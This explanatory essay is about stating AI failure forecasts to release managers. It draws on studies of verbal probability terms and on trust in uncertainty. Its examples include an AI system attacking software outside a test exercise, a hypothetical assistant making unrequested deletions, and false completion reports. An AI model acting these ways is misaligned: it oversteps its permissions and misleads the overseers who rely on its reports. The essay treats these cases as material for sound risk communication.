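The two organisations give different advice for cases like the deletion forecast. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to describe findings with limited evidence and low agreement in those words, without a probability. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. For a release decision, ODNI's advice is better because the managers have to either release the assistant or postpone it. If the experts give no probability, the managers will have to guess one with less knowledge.

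### How people read probability words

People often disagree about what phrases such as "very likely" mean. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports, including a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors meant.

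When participants saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. The overlap was 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets, but only 39% when participants had a link to the official table, because fewer than half of them clicked on it. Putting the number in the sentence is therefore more effective than defining the word in an appendix.

The overlap figures understate how well people understood the terms. Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between a participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two, so someone who read "very unlikely" as 10–15% would score only 33%, even though that range lies entirely within the official 5–20%. Adding numbers in brackets still made a large difference, raising the share of participants' best estimates that fell inside the official range from 59% with words alone to 82%.

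"Unlikely" had the lowest overlap of the four terms tested, which is a problem for anyone who reports on rare failures. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people associated the word with things that never happen. In one experiment, readers still leaned towards extreme outcomes when they saw "unlikely (20% chance)", but not when they saw "20% chance (unlikely)". A forecaster who uses both should put the number first.

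Other words can exaggerate a risk. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. A manager at the telephone company who was told that deletions were "rare", and read the word this way, would expect 100,000 of them in a million conversations. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that readers interpret likelihood words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem.

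Even if everyone learned the same scale, it would have too few terms to distinguish between rates of rare AI failures. The lowest IPCC term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%. It applies to deletion rates of both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million conversations, although the first is a thousand times as high.

### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Experts may worry that admitting how little they know will make managers stop listening. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested a similar worry about official statistics in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total.

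In the first experiment, some participants read a single estimate, for example that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the numbers was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal warning.

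Across the four online experiments, giving a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A verbal warning reduced trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. On the BBC website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

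Some loss of trust is reasonable, because an uncertain number deserves less trust than a certain one. The verbal warning may have reduced trust more because it left readers to imagine how wrong the number could be. In the third experiment, adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it failed as a warning because readers did not perceive any more uncertainty.

The telephone company's interval is much wider than the one in the first experiment, since its upper end is four times its lower end. But in the third experiment, reporting a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000 barely reduced trust. Writing the same uncertainty as "±99,000" reduced trust by about half a point. In the fourth experiment, a ± sign did not significantly reduce trust, so the difference between the two formats may not be reliable.

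These results concern how the public reacts to facts about the present and the past. Managers who must act on a forecast might react differently. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) describe a growing body of research in which openness about statistical uncertainty does not undermine credibility, but they say it was unclear whether this applied to the COVID-19 pandemic.

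A forecaster's credibility also depends on whether the event happens. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that when forecasters had called an event improbable, those who had used numbers were more credible if it happened, and those who had used words were more credible if it didn't. The telephone company's experts would therefore look better after a deletion if they had said "10%", and better after a month without one if they had said "very unlikely". Since a month without a deletion is more probable, experts who care about their reputation have a reason to prefer words.

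Collins and Mandel also found that words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the opposite. "A deletion is unlikely" sounds like advice to go ahead, whereas "There is a 10% chance of a deletion" leaves more of the decision to the managers, who know how much harm a deletion would do. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both probabilities, in this case a 10% chance of at least one deletion and a 90% chance of none, to avoid pushing readers either way.

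### What published statements allow a reader to infer

OpenAI's June 2026 summary of its replay method makes some claims that later evidence could contradict. It reports a median error of 1.5x, meaning that half of the forecasts were within that factor of the real rate. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 would produce 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000. If forecasts from the revised simulation are as accurate as the earlier ones, there is about an even chance that the real rate is between 5.7 and 12.9. The 1.5x figure would look doubtful if at least 15 of the next 20 forecasts missed by more than that, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the figure were correct and the forecasts were independent.

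OpenAI adds that the method's tail errors "can be roughly 10x larger", but does not say how often, so it is hard to imagine a result that would contradict the claim. The frequency matters because, as OpenAI acknowledges, even occasional large errors make it hard to tell whether a predicted jump in bad behaviour is real. OpenAI is clearer about what the method cannot detect, warning that a million simulated conversations are unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing such a failure is about 10%.

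In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the exercise in 60 of 499 simulated runs. If the runs were independent, the rate in that test is probably between 9% and 15%. Another team could show that this range is wrong by repeating the test with the same model and instructions and getting 30%. The result does not predict a rate in public use, so no rate observed there could contradict it. A reader who concludes that Astra attacks outside systems in 12% of its ordinary work is making a forecast that the institute did not make.

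Developers can also describe a risk without a number. Suppose the telephone company called the risk of a deletion "very low" for one version and "low" for the next. Readers would reasonably infer that the risk had risen, but they could not tell by how much. They also could not tell whether the assistant had become more dangerous, the testers had found new evidence about the same danger, or the company had changed what it meant by "low". A deletion would not prove either statement wrong, and anyone checking the statements could test only the ranking of the two versions.

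Or the company could write that it "cannot rule out" a deletion. This is true of almost any failure, whether its probability is 0.1% or 60%, and would be false only if the company already had evidence ruling it out. The phrase is still useful if it triggers a rule. If the company has promised to keep the confirmation screen on until its tests rule out a deletion rate above 1 in 100,000, "we cannot rule it out" means that the screen stays on. To check this, a reader needs to know the rate, the evidence required and the rule.

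### What a statement to the managers must contain

A manager who reads only one page about a failure should find seven things on it:

- **The rate or probability**, with the exact event and number of conversations it covers.
- **An interval**, with the probability that the truth lies inside it. If the counts give a narrower interval than the experts do, the statement should explain why.
- **The expected number of cases** at the planned exposure. For a rare and severe failure, the average can mislead. If there is a 6% chance of a fault that would cause about 100 deletions, the average is six, but the likely outcomes are none or about 100. The managers should see both.
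- **The conditions of the trial**, including the version of the assistant, its safeguards, the kind of customer and the grader.
- **The forecasters' record on similar questions**, including their worst error as well as their typical one. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that nobody yet had a track record of forecasting what future models could do, and that dangerous models might arrive before anyone could build one. If there is no record, the statement should say so.
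- **What nobody tested.**
- **What observation would change the estimate.** ODNI asks analysts to name such signs where appropriate. Choosing them in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news.

The company's statement on false completion reports could then read:

> If we release version 2 with the deletion screen on and without the log check, we expect 2 in every 1,000 conversations with household customers in the first four weeks to contain a false completion report. There is an 80% chance the rate will be between 1 and 4 per 1,000, and a 10% chance it will be higher. In a million conversations, this means about 2,000 cases, probably between 1,000 and 4,000. The estimate comes from 3,000 simulated conversations, in which the grader archived on 1 October found 6 cases. About half of those may be false alarms. Our interval is slightly wider than chance alone would require, because real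 customers may differ from simulated ones. The previous assistant's rate was 3 per 1,000, and the trial is only weak evidence that version 2 is better. We have made too few forecasts to know how accurate we are. In a study of a chat model, 15 of 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate, and the worst was wrong by a factor of 21. We did not test small firms, or the end of the month, when the account system rejects more changes. If the grader finds more than 290 cases in the first two days, the rate is above our interval and we will revise the forecast.

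The statement on deletions has to keep what the trial showed apart from what the experts believe:

> We do not know how often version 2 will delete a record that the customer did not ask it to delete. It did so in none of 3,000 simulated conversations. If real conversations are like the simulated ones, the rate is unlikely to be above 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no deletions in the trial. That limit would still mean 1,000 deletions in a million conversations, or 5,000 if we allow for differences between the trial and real use. The trial gives almost no evidence about whether the rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. We think there is a 10% chance of at least one unrequested deletion in the first million conversations. Our three individual estimates were 5%, 10% and 40%. They depend mainly on how well we expect the confirmation screen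 to work, and we have no track record of predicting deletions. The worst case we know of is a customer with two accounts under the same name, which we did not test. We expect about 200 such conversations in a million. If version 2 confuses the accounts half of the time and nobody stops it, it will delete about 100 wrong records. If it makes even one unrequested deletion in real use, we will withdraw the 10% estimate and make a new one.

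Writing down what nobody tested may lead the company to test it. If the assistant deletes the wrong account half the time, ten simulated conversations with such customers have a 99.9% chance of revealing the fault. The managers should ask for that test before discussing whether a 10% risk is acceptable.

### The objection that numbers give false precision

The 10% in the second statement looks like a measurement, although it is the middle answer of three people who disagree. A manager might remember the number and forget the paragraph around it. Intelligence agencies have argued for decades about whether to attach numbers to their judgements. According to an account published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in January 1976 with putting percentages into two of its main series of reports. Wintle and colleagues describe a later trial in a Canadian intelligence unit,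 where an analyst named Barnes promoted numbers beside probability words from 2004 to 2011. His colleagues resisted at first, partly because readers might think the percentages had been calculated scientifically. Barnes reported that they got used to the numbers and that people paid more attention to the analysts' judgements as a result. This is one advocate's account of his own project, so it shows only that such a system can work.

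The usual objection to stating confidence in words is that the statements can't be scored. In an example from the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility". That statement could not have been proved wrong whether or not an attack happened, and a hundred like it would not show whether the officials were calibrated.

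Forecasts stated in words can be checked if the words have published definitions. If analysts call 50 events "very unlikely" under ICD 203, between 5% and 20% of them should happen, and anyone can check whether they do. But the ranges are too wide for some decisions. If the managers would postpone the release at any probability above 5%, they can't decide based on "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale, because it covers 0% to 10%.

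Experts can reduce false precision and still give numbers. They can round, because "10%" implies less precision than "9.7%", and they can report the spread of their answers so that the managers can check whether it affects the decision. With a threshold of 5%, the spread hardly matters, because none of the three experts gave a lower probability. If the company had backups and a threshold of 20%, two experts' answers would favour release and the third's would favour postponing it. The managers should find out what the third expert knows before they rely on the 10%.
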